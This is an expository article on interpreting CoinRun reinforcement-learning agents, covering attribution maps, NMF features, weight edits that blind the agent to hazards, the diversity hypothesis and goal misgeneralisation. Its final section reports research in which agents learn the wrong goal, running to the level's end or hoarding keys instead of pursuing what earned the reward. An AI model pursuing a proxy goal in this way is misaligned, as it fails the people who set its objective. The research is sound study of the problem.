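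However, no ordinary screen leaves the whole of layer 2b inactive, and the activations partway along the path may not correspond to any screen either. The path could instead run through images. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) uses this approach, starting from a baseline image and computing how much of the change in the output passes through each hidden neuron, a measure called conductance. For CoinRun, the inputs would still be unfamiliar, because the path would lead from a black screen through darkened versions of the game.

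A positive attribution also doesn't guarantee that strengthening the feature would raise the value. If the buzzsaw feature in the same function F has an activation of 2 while the coin feature stays at 1, integrated gradients gives the coin +0.1 and the buzzsaw −0.4. But the gradient with respect to c is now 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so a slightly stronger coin feature would lower the value. The coin's attribution is still positive because integrated gradients averages the gradient over the whole path from zero, and most of the coin's positive effect arises early on that path, while the buzzsaw activation is low.

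Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind for every attribution method that is complete and that treats each feature separately when the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both qualify. For reasonably flexible networks, no rule for reading such attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing at determining whether a small increase in a feature raises or lowers the output. The result concerns the worst case, so it does not mean that the CoinRun maps are usually wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the network repeatedly with the feature changed.

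Researchers often want to know which action an agent will take, but the value function does not choose actions. Positive and negative attributions for the value function can therefore mislead about behaviour, particularly in an agent that has learned the wrong goal. The same method also works for the policy's outputs.

### Choosing features by their effect

If the filters keep the map the same size, as they usually do, layer 2b has 32 by 32 positions and 32 channels, so a single screen yields 32,768 attributions. Summing them over the channels would give an ordinary saliency map, which wouldn't distinguish a coin from a buzzsaw. The researchers used NMF to reduce the channels to a few directions and gave each direction its own colour.

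The idea comes from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which recommends choosing what to factorise according to the purpose. Factorising activations summarises what the network detects, while factorising attributions summarises what caused its current output. Its method computes new groups for every image. The CoinRun researchers instead computed one set of groups from a few thousand observations, so each colour means the same thing throughout a recording of play.

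NMF accepts only non-negative numbers, and attributions can be negative. Let M be the table of attributions, arranged in the same way as a table of activations. The researchers split it into

M⁺ = max(M, 0) and M⁻ = max(−M, 0),

so that M = M⁺ − M⁻, and stacked M⁻ underneath M⁺. A row with attributions of 0.2, −0.2 and 0 thus becomes two rows, one with 0.2, 0 and 0 and the other with 0, 0.2 and 0. NMF then factorises the taller table. Both halves share the resulting directions, so the direction for buzzsaws can have positive attribution in one place and negative attribution in another. Semi-non-negative factorisation, which *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* applies to language models, relaxes the restriction on signs and so can take a table with negative entries as it is.

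The directions from attributions were more relevant than those from activations, especially when the researchers kept only a few. NMF usually minimises the squared error, so it reproduces large entries most closely. Suppose a wall channel has an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.001, while a coin channel has an activation of 1 and a gradient of 0.05. When NMF is applied to activations, leaving out the wall adds 25 times as much squared error as leaving out the coin. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives attributions of 0.005 for the wall and 0.05 for the coin, so leaving out the coin then adds 100 times as much squared error as leaving out the wall.

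Attribution-based NMF with four directions found buzzsaw obstacles, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right, all of which matter to success. The first four of the 16 activation-based directions were two kinds of wall, the left end of a platform, and a mixture of velocity information and the edge of the screen. The comparison slightly favours attributions, because the four activation-based directions came from a factorisation with 16 directions, not one recomputed with four. As before, nearly every direction was close to a single channel, so NMF mostly selected channels in this network.

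### Tracing failures step by step

The researchers built an interface that shows the recorded screens beside maps of positive and negative attribution, together with the value, the policy's probabilities and the action taken. Dataset examples show what each colour represents. The agent failed about one in 200 levels, and the researchers used the interface to examine some of these failures.

In one failure, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw and hid it while the agent was in mid-air. The agent drifted too far to the right, and the buzzsaw came back into view too late for the agent to avoid it. In another, the agent pressed down while standing on a box, which makes the character step off, and there was an enemy below. Pressing down straight after up also cancels a jump, and the researchers think the agent was delaying one. In a third, the platform where the agent was going to land went out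 of view below the screen during the jump, and the agent did not move far enough right to reach it.

The hidden buzzsaw and the vanished platform both caused trouble because the agent has no memory. Chance also contributed to some failures, because the agent picks its actions at random according to the policy's probabilities and sometimes picks a poor one.

These explanations are plausible, and the researchers say they could usually work out why the agent failed a level. But the researchers chose the examples, and someone who knew the agent had no memory might have reached the same conclusions from plain video. The maps help by showing whether the network detected an object at a given moment. One could test the explanation of the first failure by redrawing the same screen with the enemy moved aside and checking whether the policy changed.

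### A false coin and a false buzzsaw

The researchers also searched for mistakes in levels that the agent might well complete. They used generalised advantage estimation (GAE), a quantity that training already computes to judge how well each action turned out. It starts from the error in the value function from one time step to the next,

δₜ = rₜ + γV(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ),

where rₜ is the reward. GAE adds up this error and the later ones, weighting the error k steps ahead by (γλ)ᵏ, with γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95. A very high or low total means either that something unexpected happened or that the value function was wrong.

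This search found two cases in which the network responded to an object that was not there, which the researchers call hallucinations. In one, the value rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single time step, when the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which happened to be next to a wall, for a coin. In the other, the value fell from 94 to 85 per cent for a single time step, when the network mistook the agent's character, grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. If the value then returned to 94 per cent, and the coin counts as a reward of 1, the error at the low point is 0.999 × 0.94 − 0.85, or about +0.089. An error this large is easy to find in a long recording where nothing else unusual happens.

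Attribution was useful here because a sudden change in the value doesn't show its own cause. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen when the value dropped, and without the attribution map one would naturally have blamed it. Much more of the negative attribution was on the crouching character. Neither mistake lasted long enough to affect what the agent did.

Dataset examples could not show whether the coin feature responds to the coin, the long wall that always accompanies it, or a few yellow pixels. The feature's response to the false coin, a yellowish curve beside a wall, shows that a real coin is not necessary. This fits the researchers' view that the network relies on simple visual shortcuts, but it does not show whether the wall contributed. Painting over the wall and then over the curve, and measuring the feature each time, would answer that for this screen.

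### Concentrated attribution

Attribution in these maps is concentrated in very few places, which would be unusual in an image classifier. On one screen, after the reduction to four directions, the ten largest of about 4,000 combinations of position and direction accounted for more than 80 per cent of the total size of the attributions.

The researchers thought this might be another sign of visual shortcuts. A detector for a small arrangement of pixels responds at only one or two positions, while a classifier's detector for fur responds all over a dog. This explanation is reasonable, but a game screen also contains few objects that affect the agent's chances, and that alone would leave most positions with little attribution. To make the maps readable, the researchers spread each attribution over neighbouring positions, so that larger coloured spots show stronger attributions. This makes the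 maps less exact about location.

### Why the sign can be wrong

Coins usually had positive attribution and enemies negative, but there were exceptions. In one case, the buzzsaw direction had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right beside it, though it makes little sense for the left part of a buzzsaw to be good for the agent and the right part bad.

The researchers' best guess is collinearity, where two features rise and fall together so consistently that training cannot separate their effects. For example, suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the coin and the long wall at the end of a level come into view. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. As long as the two appear together, both solutions predict equally well, so training does not favour the more sensible one. In the second case, the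 wall has negative attribution even though its appearance means the agent has nearly succeeded.

In some cases, a misleading sign even makes the prediction more accurate. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe a task with two inputs,

x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η,

where z is the quantity to predict and η is interference unrelated to it. On its own, x₂ is useless. But a network that computes x₁ − x₂ recovers z exactly, because subtracting x₂ removes the interference. If z = 1 and η = 0.5, integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives +1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂. An input such as x₂ is called a suppressor variable, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists integrated gradients among many popular methods that credit such variables.

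Suppression could explain why neighbouring positions in the CoinRun map have opposite signs. The buzzsaw channel might respond to both a buzzsaw and some background texture at one position, and to the texture alone at the next. Later layers could then subtract one response from the other. The researchers mention correlations between nearby pixels as a possible source of the problem, but nobody has shown that this subtraction happens.

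Wilming and colleagues regard attribution to a suppressor as a fault in the method, because they count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. This seems too strict for understanding a network. The network uses x₂, and setting x₂ to zero changes the output by exactly the amount integrated gradients assigns to it. The mistake is to interpret −0.5 as evidence that x₂ indicates a lower z.

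Discarding every feature that is uninformative on its own would not fix the maps either. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example of two features that are informative only in combination, so testing each one separately would miss both. The same paper explains that suppressors become informative because x₁ depends on both z and η, so anyone who knows x₁ can learn more about z by also learning η. In CoinRun, changing the screen would show more directly which solution a network uses. Erasing the wall but leaving the coin should raise the value by 1 point under the 3 − 1 solution and lower it by 1 point under the 1 + 1 solution.

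### Outlier frames

Attribution was most unusual on screens where the network produced extreme values. When the false buzzsaw lowered the value, most of the NMF directions had both large positive and large negative attribution. A considerable part of the attribution also lay outside these directions, and the interface showed it as a separate residual. The researchers computed the directions from a large set of equally weighted observations, so a few unusual screens had little influence on them.

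They had no good explanation for the mixture of signs and suggested that features might interact in more complicated ways on such screens. If so, ten points along the path may be too few there. Comparing the sum of the attributions with V(x) − F(0) would reveal a poor approximation, although a correct sum would not rule out complicated interactions. The false buzzsaw is therefore less certain than the plain description suggests, because the explanation depends on a map from the kind of screen where the maps are hardest to interpret. Redrawing the screen with the character in another colour would provide independent evidence.

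### Blinding the agent to one hazard

The researchers tested their interpretation by editing the network's weights. They removed the direction labelled as buzzsaws from the next layer's input and let the agent play. If the label was right, the agent should run into more buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. They then made a separate edit for enemies moving left.

Let v be the NMF direction for the hazard, a list of 32 numbers with one for each channel. The matrix

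P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes the part of any activation list that points along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. With two channels and v = (2, 0), for example, P turns the activations (3, 1) into (0, 1). Layer 3a, the next convolutional layer, has a 32 by 32 table of weights for each of the 25 positions in its filters. The researchers multiplied each of these tables by P, which has the same effect as applying P to the activations that enter the layer. Because v was close to a single channel, this nearly amounts to setting that channel's outgoing weights to zero. They did not retrain the agent afterwards.

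They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it had hit when it failed. They also ran the original agent with the buzzsaws made invisible. The table gives the percentage of all levels on which the agent failed for each reason.

| Agent and game | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
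| Edited to be blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to be blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The first edit made failures from buzzsaws about 34 times as common, and the second made failures from left-moving enemies about 29 times as common. Each edit also serves as a control for the other. Collisions with buzzsaws stayed at 0.36 per cent after the edit for enemies, but they should have risen if removing any direction from layer 2b made the agent clumsy.

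This experiment provides much stronger evidence than most claims based on saliency maps have had. The researchers predicted which object the agent would start to hit, changed the network accordingly, and measured the result over thousands of levels. The result shows that the agent uses the buzzsaw direction to avoid buzzsaws and needs it for little else, but it does not confirm the sizes or signs of individual attributions. The policy and the value function both receive their input through layer 2b, so the edit affected both, and the agent would have hit more buzzsaws even if the sign of every attribution to the value function had been wrong.

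The buzzsaw edit had no statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities, as the researchers report. They report the same for the edit for left-moving enemies, but that edit also raised failures from right-moving enemies from 12 levels in 10,000 to 97, far more than chance would produce. They note that enemies can change direction. An agent that does not react to an enemy coming from the right may be standing in its way when it turns round, and the failure is then wrongly counted as one from a right-moving enemy. The edited direction might also carry some information about enemies moving right. Running the agent in levels where enemies never turn would distinguish between these explanations.

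### What the edit left behind

The edit made the agent only partly blind to buzzsaws. It raised failures from buzzsaws by 12.39 percentage points, compared with 31.83 points when the buzzsaws were invisible and the agent had no information about them. The edit therefore produced about 39 per cent of the effect of complete blindness. The researchers briefly tried repeating the edit on further directions and reached around 50 per cent, but could not go higher without harming the agent's other abilities.

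The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. No connections bypass layer 2b, so the remaining information has to pass through that layer in other directions. One candidate is the direction that the researchers had linked with both buzzsaws and platforms using dataset examples. Removing it would presumably make the agent worse at using platforms, which could be why they could not get much further without side effects. The interface revealed the most important buzzsaw feature but left out much of what the agent uses to detect buzzsaws.

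Both edits made the agent worse. The researchers asked whether editing could also improve a network, and Marks and colleagues later improved a classifier built on a language model this way. They had trained it to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female, so it learned to rely on gender. They used integrated gradients to find the most influential sparse-autoencoder features, had a person pick out those that concerned gender, and set them to zero. On balanced data, accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent, while accuracy at predicting gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 per cent, close to chance.

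That method works when the unwanted information has its own features. The false coin is a harder case because the network detected it with the same feature that detects real coins. Removing that feature entirely would stop the mistake but also make the agent worse at detecting the coin it has to collect.

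## CoinRun agents trained on fewer levels, and the diversity hypothesis

The CoinRun researchers had much more success finding interpretable features in layer 2b than in the agent's other convolutional layers. Layer 2b detects objects, and the game's level generator randomises the positions of those objects. The researchers also had to train on many random levels to get any interpretable features at all.

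The researchers suspected a connection and proposed the diversity hypothesis. It holds that, at any level of abstraction, networks tend to develop interpretable features if their training data vary enough at that level, and only if they do. In CoinRun, the low level consists of colours and small patterns, the middle level of objects, and the high level of how the game unfolds. Only the middle level varies much. There are few visual patterns, and the early layers seem to contain mostly memorised arrangements of colours. The game also follows a few simple rules, and the late-layer features seem to be mixtures of object combinations that the researchers could not decipher.

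The match between layer 2b and the randomised layouts could have another cause. The researchers named features by looking at small patches of the screen, and people have ready names for objects. A patch can show a coin, but it can't easily show that an enemy is about to reach the platform where the agent will land. The late layers may therefore contain orderly features that can't be recognised from patches. This explanation doesn't account for the early layers, since the edges and textures in GoogLeNet's early layers are easy to name.

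### The argument for each direction

For the "only if" direction, the researchers expect people to understand a feature only if it is general. When training data lack diversity, a network can do well by memorising them, so training does not favour general features. An agent that repeatedly sees the same 100 levels can learn to jump whenever a particular background shape appears.

The weak point of the diversity hypothesis is the link between being general and being interpretable. A feature that responds to one background shape is not general, yet a person could describe it in a sentence. A network that has memorised thousands of such shapes would be tedious to describe, but because of their number rather than because each one is hard to understand.

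The researchers do not think the "if" direction holds strictly, because a feature must also be relevant to the task. If the sky changed colour at random, the training images would be more diverse, but the agent would not benefit from representing the colour. They still expect this direction to hold very often in practice, because they think a lack of diversity is usually what stops a network from generalising. This expectation also assumes that people can understand general features, which is far from certain for high-level ones. For example, a network could learn a sound strategic concept that people have no word for.

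### From 100 levels to 100,000

To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained agents on fixed sets of levels, using seven set sizes and two agents for each size. Every agent completed more than 99 per cent of its training levels. The researchers then tested each agent on 10,000 levels drawn from the generator's full range.

Two researchers used the attribution interface to independently rate eight features of each agent, without knowing how many levels it had been trained on. They considered how consistently a feature focused on the same objects and whether its attribution to the value function made sense (background objects, for example, should not have been relevant). For each number of training levels, the table shows the average of the two agents' success rates and the average of the four ratings.

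| Training levels | Success on unseen levels | Features rated interpretable | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% | 3.75% and 52.5% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% | 6.25% and 22.5% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% | 10% and 21.25% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% | 23.75% and 45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% | 53.75% and 90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 75% and 90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% | 70% and 96.25% |

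(A rating of 52.5 per cent would be 4.2 features out of eight, so the raters must have given partial credit or scored each feature several times.)

Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, success on unseen levels improved by 11 percentage points, but the interpretability ratings stayed low. Nearly all the rise in the ratings came between 1,000 and 30,000 levels. According to OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark*, agents for all 16 games in that collection needed 500 to 1,000 training levels before they could generalise to new ones. It seems that an agent can begin to generalise long before most of its features become interpretable, though the comparison is rough because the collection has its own version of CoinRun.

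An agent trained on 100 levels had a value function that increased smoothly during play, which suggests that the agent had memorised how many steps were left. With a discount of 0.999 per step, the correct value is 0.61 when the coin is 500 steps away, 0.82 at 200 steps and 0.90 at 100. An agent that recognises the level can follow this curve closely, but in an unfamiliar level it has to revise its estimate whenever a new hazard or the coin comes into view. This agent had no memory of earlier screens, so it had to work out its place in the level from the current one, and the features it used focused on irrelevant background objects.

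*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a more extreme example of memorisation. Agents played a fixed sequence of levels, starting from the first on every attempt and stopping as soon as they failed. They became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. Testing them on randomly chosen levels showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

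### How far to trust the ratings

The researchers call the ratings "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven". They say the ratings are flawed mainly because the raters could guess something about the number of levels from the interface, where a smooth value curve suggests that the agent has memorised its levels. A rater who expected such an agent to be hard to interpret might have scored it harshly.

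Rating was tedious, so the researchers stopped once they thought the trend was clear. Stopping this way tends to exaggerate weak trends, because early ratings can show a trend by chance, but it is unlikely to have produced a rise from 14 to 84 per cent by itself.

The two raters often disagreed, with an average gap of 17 percentage points across all 14 agents. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one rater gave 52.5 per cent and the other 8.75 per cent. Even so, every rating for an agent trained on 10,000 levels or more was at least 53.75 per cent, and every rating for an agent trained on 1,000 levels or fewer was at most 52.5 per cent. The contrast between few and many levels therefore holds despite the disagreement. But the apparent fall from 100 to 300 levels depends on the single rating of 52.5 per cent, without which the average at 100 levels would be only 9 per cent.

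The second rating criterion assumes part of the conclusion, which is a more serious problem and one that better blinding would not fix. An agent that uses a background shape to tell where it is in a memorised level is using a reliable clue. The researchers understood this well enough to explain what the 100-level agent was doing, but such a feature still counted as less interpretable under their criteria. If "interpretable" partly means "relies on what would matter in a new level", interpretability is bound to rise with generalisation. The published scores combine both criteria, but separate scores would show whether features also became more consistent, which is the more interesting claim.

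### Diversity or generalisation

The researchers think diversity may lead to interpretable features by improving generalisation. But the table would look much the same if training on more levels improved generalisation and interpretability separately.

The published figures include two agents for each number of levels, which allows a small check. If generalisation makes features interpretable, the agent in each pair that did better on unseen levels should usually have the higher ratings. It did for the three largest training sets, but it had the lower ratings for the four smallest. The check is weak, since the paired agents' success rates differed by at most 2.3 percentage points and the ratings are noisy. Still, these data show no sign that better generalisation goes with more interpretable features when the number of levels is fixed. A more informative test would keep the number of levels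 fixed, improve generalisation in some other way, such as a penalty on large weights, and have people rate the features again.

Memorisation is easier to measure than interpretability. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured it using the mutual information I(Z; L), which is how much a network's activations Z reveal about which training level L the agent is in. They compared Procgen agents whose policy and value function share most of a network with agents that have a separate network for each. The separate policy network held 20 per cent less information about the level than the shared network, and the separate value network held 35 per cent more.

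A value function can benefit from identifying the level, because the coin is farther away in some levels than in others. The CoinRun agents used a shared network, and the interface selected features by their attribution to the value function. The ratings may therefore have mostly covered the part of the network where memorisation was worst. If the researchers had selected features by their attribution to the policy, the agents trained on few levels might have received better ratings. This is a guess, because Garcin and colleagues did not rate interpretability.

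They also give a formula that might seem to answer one of the CoinRun researchers' open questions, whether one can predict how much diversity an agent needs. The gap between the average value on the training levels and on all levels is at most

√(2D² · I(Z; L) / n),

where n is the number of training levels, Z here comes from the policy's network, and no value is larger than D/2 in size. Count a completed CoinRun level as ½ and a failed one as −½, and ignore discounting. Then D is 1, and the gap in value equals the gap in success rate. The identity of one level out of 1,000 amounts to at most ln 1,000, or 6.9, units of information, so the formula would limit the gap to 12 percentage points. The CoinRun agents trained on 1,000 levels had a gap of about 25 points.

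The formula therefore cannot hold if I(Z; L) means information about the current level, which is the quantity Garcin and colleagues measured. It could hold for information about the whole training set, a quantity that can be far larger, but then we cannot use their measurements to work out how many levels an agent needs.

### Two refinements

Feature visualisation failed on this agent, which led the researchers to suggest two changes to the hypothesis. As first stated, it implies that a lack of variety in colours and textures should make only low-level features hard to interpret, but the optimised images for layer 2b were also useless. The researchers concluded that a lack of low-level diversity seems to make features harder to interpret at every level, perhaps because the gradient has to pass back through the early layers.

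This makes the meaning of "interpretable" depend on the method. In the same network, the features of layer 2b were interpretable from dataset examples but not from optimised images. One could keep the original hypothesis as a claim about features and treat the bad images as a limitation of gradient-based visualisation. The researchers ask for more precise definitions of "interpretable feature" and "level of abstraction".

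The researchers refined the hypothesis a second time because generated sprites and image noise did not improve the optimised images. They suggest that diversity may have to be judged by what the task requires.

This is sensible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Whenever added variety fails to help, one can reply that the task did not require the agent to deal with it. To avoid this, researchers could test the original agent on the new sprites before retraining it. If it still played well, the sprites would be a poor test of the hypothesis. If it failed at first and played well after retraining, but its features were still uninterpretable, that would count against the "if" direction.

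The kind of variety in the training levels also affects what an agent learns to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that more diverse training may help agents distinguish the reward from things that accompany it. If a million CoinRun levels all ended with a coin beside a long wall, an agent would have no reason to distinguish the coin from the wall.

### Later evidence

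As of October 2026, no one appears to have directly replicated the experiment, in CoinRun or any other game. This is surprising because the researchers released the weights of the agents trained on different numbers of levels, the interfaces used for the ratings, and agents for all 16 Procgen games. New raters could score the existing CoinRun agents with the value curves hidden, without training any networks.

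Other research on Procgen agents rarely provides evidence about the hypothesis because it does not vary the number of levels. Many of these agents may also have been trained on too few levels to develop interpretable features. *DRED* (2024), for example, uses Procgen's easy setting, which has 200 training levels. The CoinRun agents trained on 100 or 300 levels had few features that the raters could interpret, though the number of levels needed may differ between games and networks.

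Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal come closer in *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering* (NeurIPS 2025). They chose Procgen because the fixed scenes of Atari games make it hard to tell whether an agent groups screens by meaning or only by similar pixels. They added a module that places each state on a two-dimensional map and assigns it to a cluster during training, and the policy uses the cluster as part of its input. In the game Ninja, the clusters stayed consistent across attempts. The agent made small jumps in one cluster and touched a mushroom in another. People rated the clusters on questions such as whether the examples in a cluster showed the same skill, and the average scores were about 4.1 to 4.5 out of 5.

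This fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare agents trained on more and less diverse levels. The clusters also describe whole situations, whereas the CoinRun ratings concerned features that detect objects. Interestingly, people could understand these clusters, while the CoinRun researchers could make little sense of their agent's high-level features. But the extra module encourages clusters to form, and an unmodified agent might not have such clear ones.

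*Neural Distillation as a State Representation Bottleneck in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) offers indirect support for the diversity hypothesis. For each Procgen game, it trained a separate expert on each of 50 levels, then trained a student network to imitate the experts across all 50. In CoinRun, the student matched the experts' performance and, judging by saliency maps, depended less on unnecessary parts of the screen. The paper attributes this to imitation rather than the larger number of levels, but the comparison can't separate the two. Comparing students trained on 5 levels with students trained on 50 would show what the extra levels contribute.

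*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) provides very weak evidence against the hypothesis. Pandev trained five kinds of agent on only 10 CoinRun levels. One of them, which received an extra reward for reaching situations it could not predict, had saliency maps that gradually settled on platform edges and things to collect. If the hypothesis holds, an agent trained on so few levels should have few interpretable features. The evidence is weak because Pandev judged the maps by eye and did not test whether the agent used the highlighted objects.

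The robot-arm experiment by Dai and colleagues is closer to a controlled test because it varied the scenes and kept the task the same. It produced more structured images for hidden layers, which fits the hypothesis, unlike the result of the CoinRun experiment with generated sprites.

Outside reinforcement learning, GoogLeNet fits the hypothesis well, because its training photographs vary at many levels and researchers have found interpretable features in its early, middle and late layers. But at least one of its channels responds to unrelated things, and Engstrom and colleagues improved classifiers' optimised images through adversarial training, not more varied photographs. Factors other than diversity therefore matter too, which the words "tend to" in the hypothesis allow for.

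The size of the network may matter too. In some settings, a network's errors on new data rise as it becomes large enough to fit its training data exactly, then fall as it grows further, a pattern known as double descent. The CoinRun researchers speculate that a large enough network might develop interpretable features this way even without diverse data. All the agents in their experiment shared one small design, so the experiment did not test this. Comparing these agents with policies built on broadly pretrained networks would not isolate the effect of size, because those policies also differ in training data.

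The diversity hypothesis also affects which agents are worth studying first. *200 COP in MI Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, a list of open research problems, recommends starting with simple problems and the smallest network that can solve them. It warns, however, that an agent that only memorises a fixed series of steps is probably too simple to be interesting. If the hypothesis is right, such an agent may also be harder to interpret than one trained on a more varied game.

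## Agents that pursued the wrong goal, and what attribution showed of it

CoinRun varies almost everything about a level's layout except the position of the coin, which is always at the far right. An agent that runs to the end of every level earns the same reward as one that looks for the coin. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) moved the coin to find out which kind of agent the training produces. Their agents kept running to the right, and so did the published CoinRun agent, although its attribution maps had shown positive attribution for the coin.

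### The moved coin

Koch and colleagues trained their agents with PPO on 100,000 levels of the Procgen version of CoinRun, for 200 million time steps. In the test levels, the coin was at a random reachable spot. The agents still crossed chasms and dodged enemies, but they usually collected the coin only if they happened to run into it, and otherwise continued to the far wall.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the version published in 2022, defines goal misgeneralisation as what happens when an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what earned the reward. An agent has a "goal" in the paper's sense if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does, whether or not the network represents that goal anywhere.

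The share of coins an agent collects can hide the fact that it is pursuing the wrong goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested an agent on 50,000 levels in which the coin had been moved. It collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, but a script that moved and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50 per cent, so the agent's score is little evidence that it was looking for coins. Skill at avoiding hazards could account for the difference, and the researchers saw the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. The paper comes from a company presenting its own method, in which a person picks the right goal from two pictures and the agent is then retrained. The retrained agent did go back for coins and reached 71.70 per cent, only about 16 points more than the random script.

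Moving the coin in even a few training levels changes the result. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed at random 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of the time, and the more often it moved, the less often the agents ignored it. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), a forum post on the same project by Koch (as jbkjr) and Langosco, charts the results. A commenter, adamShimi, noted that 2 per cent was enough to cut these failures to about a third, though the agents also died or got stuck more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper with a similar title, describes a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to pursue coins anywhere. These agents can evidently learn to recognise and pursue a coin, but they don't need to in ordinary levels.

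Agents also learned the wrong goal in a maze game. Koch and colleagues trained an agent with a piece of cheese always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In another version, the goal was a yellow gem at a random place, so the agent could not rely on a fixed position to find it. Given a choice between a yellow star and a red gem, this agent almost always went to the star. Other researchers later studied the internals of an agent similar to the one trained with cheese.

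In one game, an agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. After training with fewer keys than chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key, even when half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the edge of the screen.

### Attribution with the coin moved

jbkjr and Langosco wanted to know why the published agent ignored a coin to which its value function gave positive attribution. They ran the CoinRun tools on levels with moved coins, and there the coin generally received no positive attribution. The features changed too. Ordinary play had yielded one coin feature, whereas the new levels yielded several features whose top patches contained coins, some together with buzzsaws and others with coloured ground. They called the results "somewhat inconclusive". The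 network seemed to be sensitive to the coin, but in a way that depended on its surroundings.

*Understanding RL Vision*'s main author, Jacob Hilton, replied in the comments. He had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he gave several reasons for caution about the maps. One was that the published agent had trained on the original CoinRun, which has velocity squares, while the moved-coin levels came from the Procgen version, which leaves them out, so the test had removed the squares as well as moving the coin.

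jbkjr and Langosco had also used the new levels both to choose the features and to compute their attribution. The interface keeps only the features with the most attribution, so a coin feature whose attribution had merely shrunk could have dropped out of the display. Hilton suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and computing their attribution on the new ones.

Attribution is an activation multiplied by an average gradient, so if the coin's attribution did fall, either factor could have dropped. Suppose it fell from 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 to 0.01. The activation may have dropped to 0.5, because the early layers respond less to a coin with no wall beside it. Or the gradient may have dropped to 0.005, because the later layers make less use of a coin in that position. Hilton expected a mixture of the two, and recording the activation alone would separate them. A drop in the gradient is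 plausible, since the dense layers have separate weights for each screen position and had only received coins from the right half.

Finally, Hilton argued that a feature with only a small weight on coins can still have coins in most of its dataset examples. On the new levels, coins lie on all kinds of ground and next to all kinds of hazard. If a feature for coloured ground responds slightly more when a coin is present, the patches that activate it most will mostly show coins on coloured ground, and it could be mistaken for a coin detector. The patches are therefore poor evidence that coin detection had spread over several features.

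Measuring the value directly gave clearer results. In one recorded episode, the value may have reacted to the coin, but it rose far more when the right-hand wall came into view. For the 2022 version, Koch and colleagues compared the values of 950 screens from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

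They also mapped the gradient of the value with respect to each pixel. They ignored the gradient's sign, which often made no sense, and found that the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They acknowledged that the maps alone could not rule out that the coin mattered somewhat. The comparison of screens addressed that question better and required no attribution.

These measurements were made on their own agent, and the published agent may differ. A coin-like shape beside a wall had briefly raised the published agent's value estimate, so its value function responded to something like a coin, at least in the usual surroundings.

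### The value function and the policy

The value function estimates how much reward the agent will collect if it keeps acting as it does. In an ordinary level, an agent that always runs to the right will probably collect the coin soon after it comes into view, because the coin lies in its path. An accurate value estimate should therefore rise when the coin appears, and the coin should receive positive attribution, even though the agent would have run the same way without it.

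By the same reasoning, a lack of attribution on a moved coin isn't necessarily a mistake. If the agent is going to run past the coin, the coin adds nothing to its expected reward. But a high value estimate at the end of a level is clearly wrong when the coin isn't there, because no reward will follow.

jbkjr and Langosco pointed out another reason for caution: the agent does not use the value estimate to choose its actions. The estimate affects the policy only during training, and the network computes the two outputs separately. In the published agent they share every layer except the last. If h is the list of 512 activations before that layer, the value and the logit for action a are

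V = w · h + b and z_a = w_a · h + b_a,

with different weights for each output. Suppose a coin raises one of the 512 activations by 1. If that activation has a weight of 0.03 for the value and 0.5 for every logit, the value rises by 3 percentage points, while all nine logits rise by 0.5 and the action probabilities stay exactly as they were.

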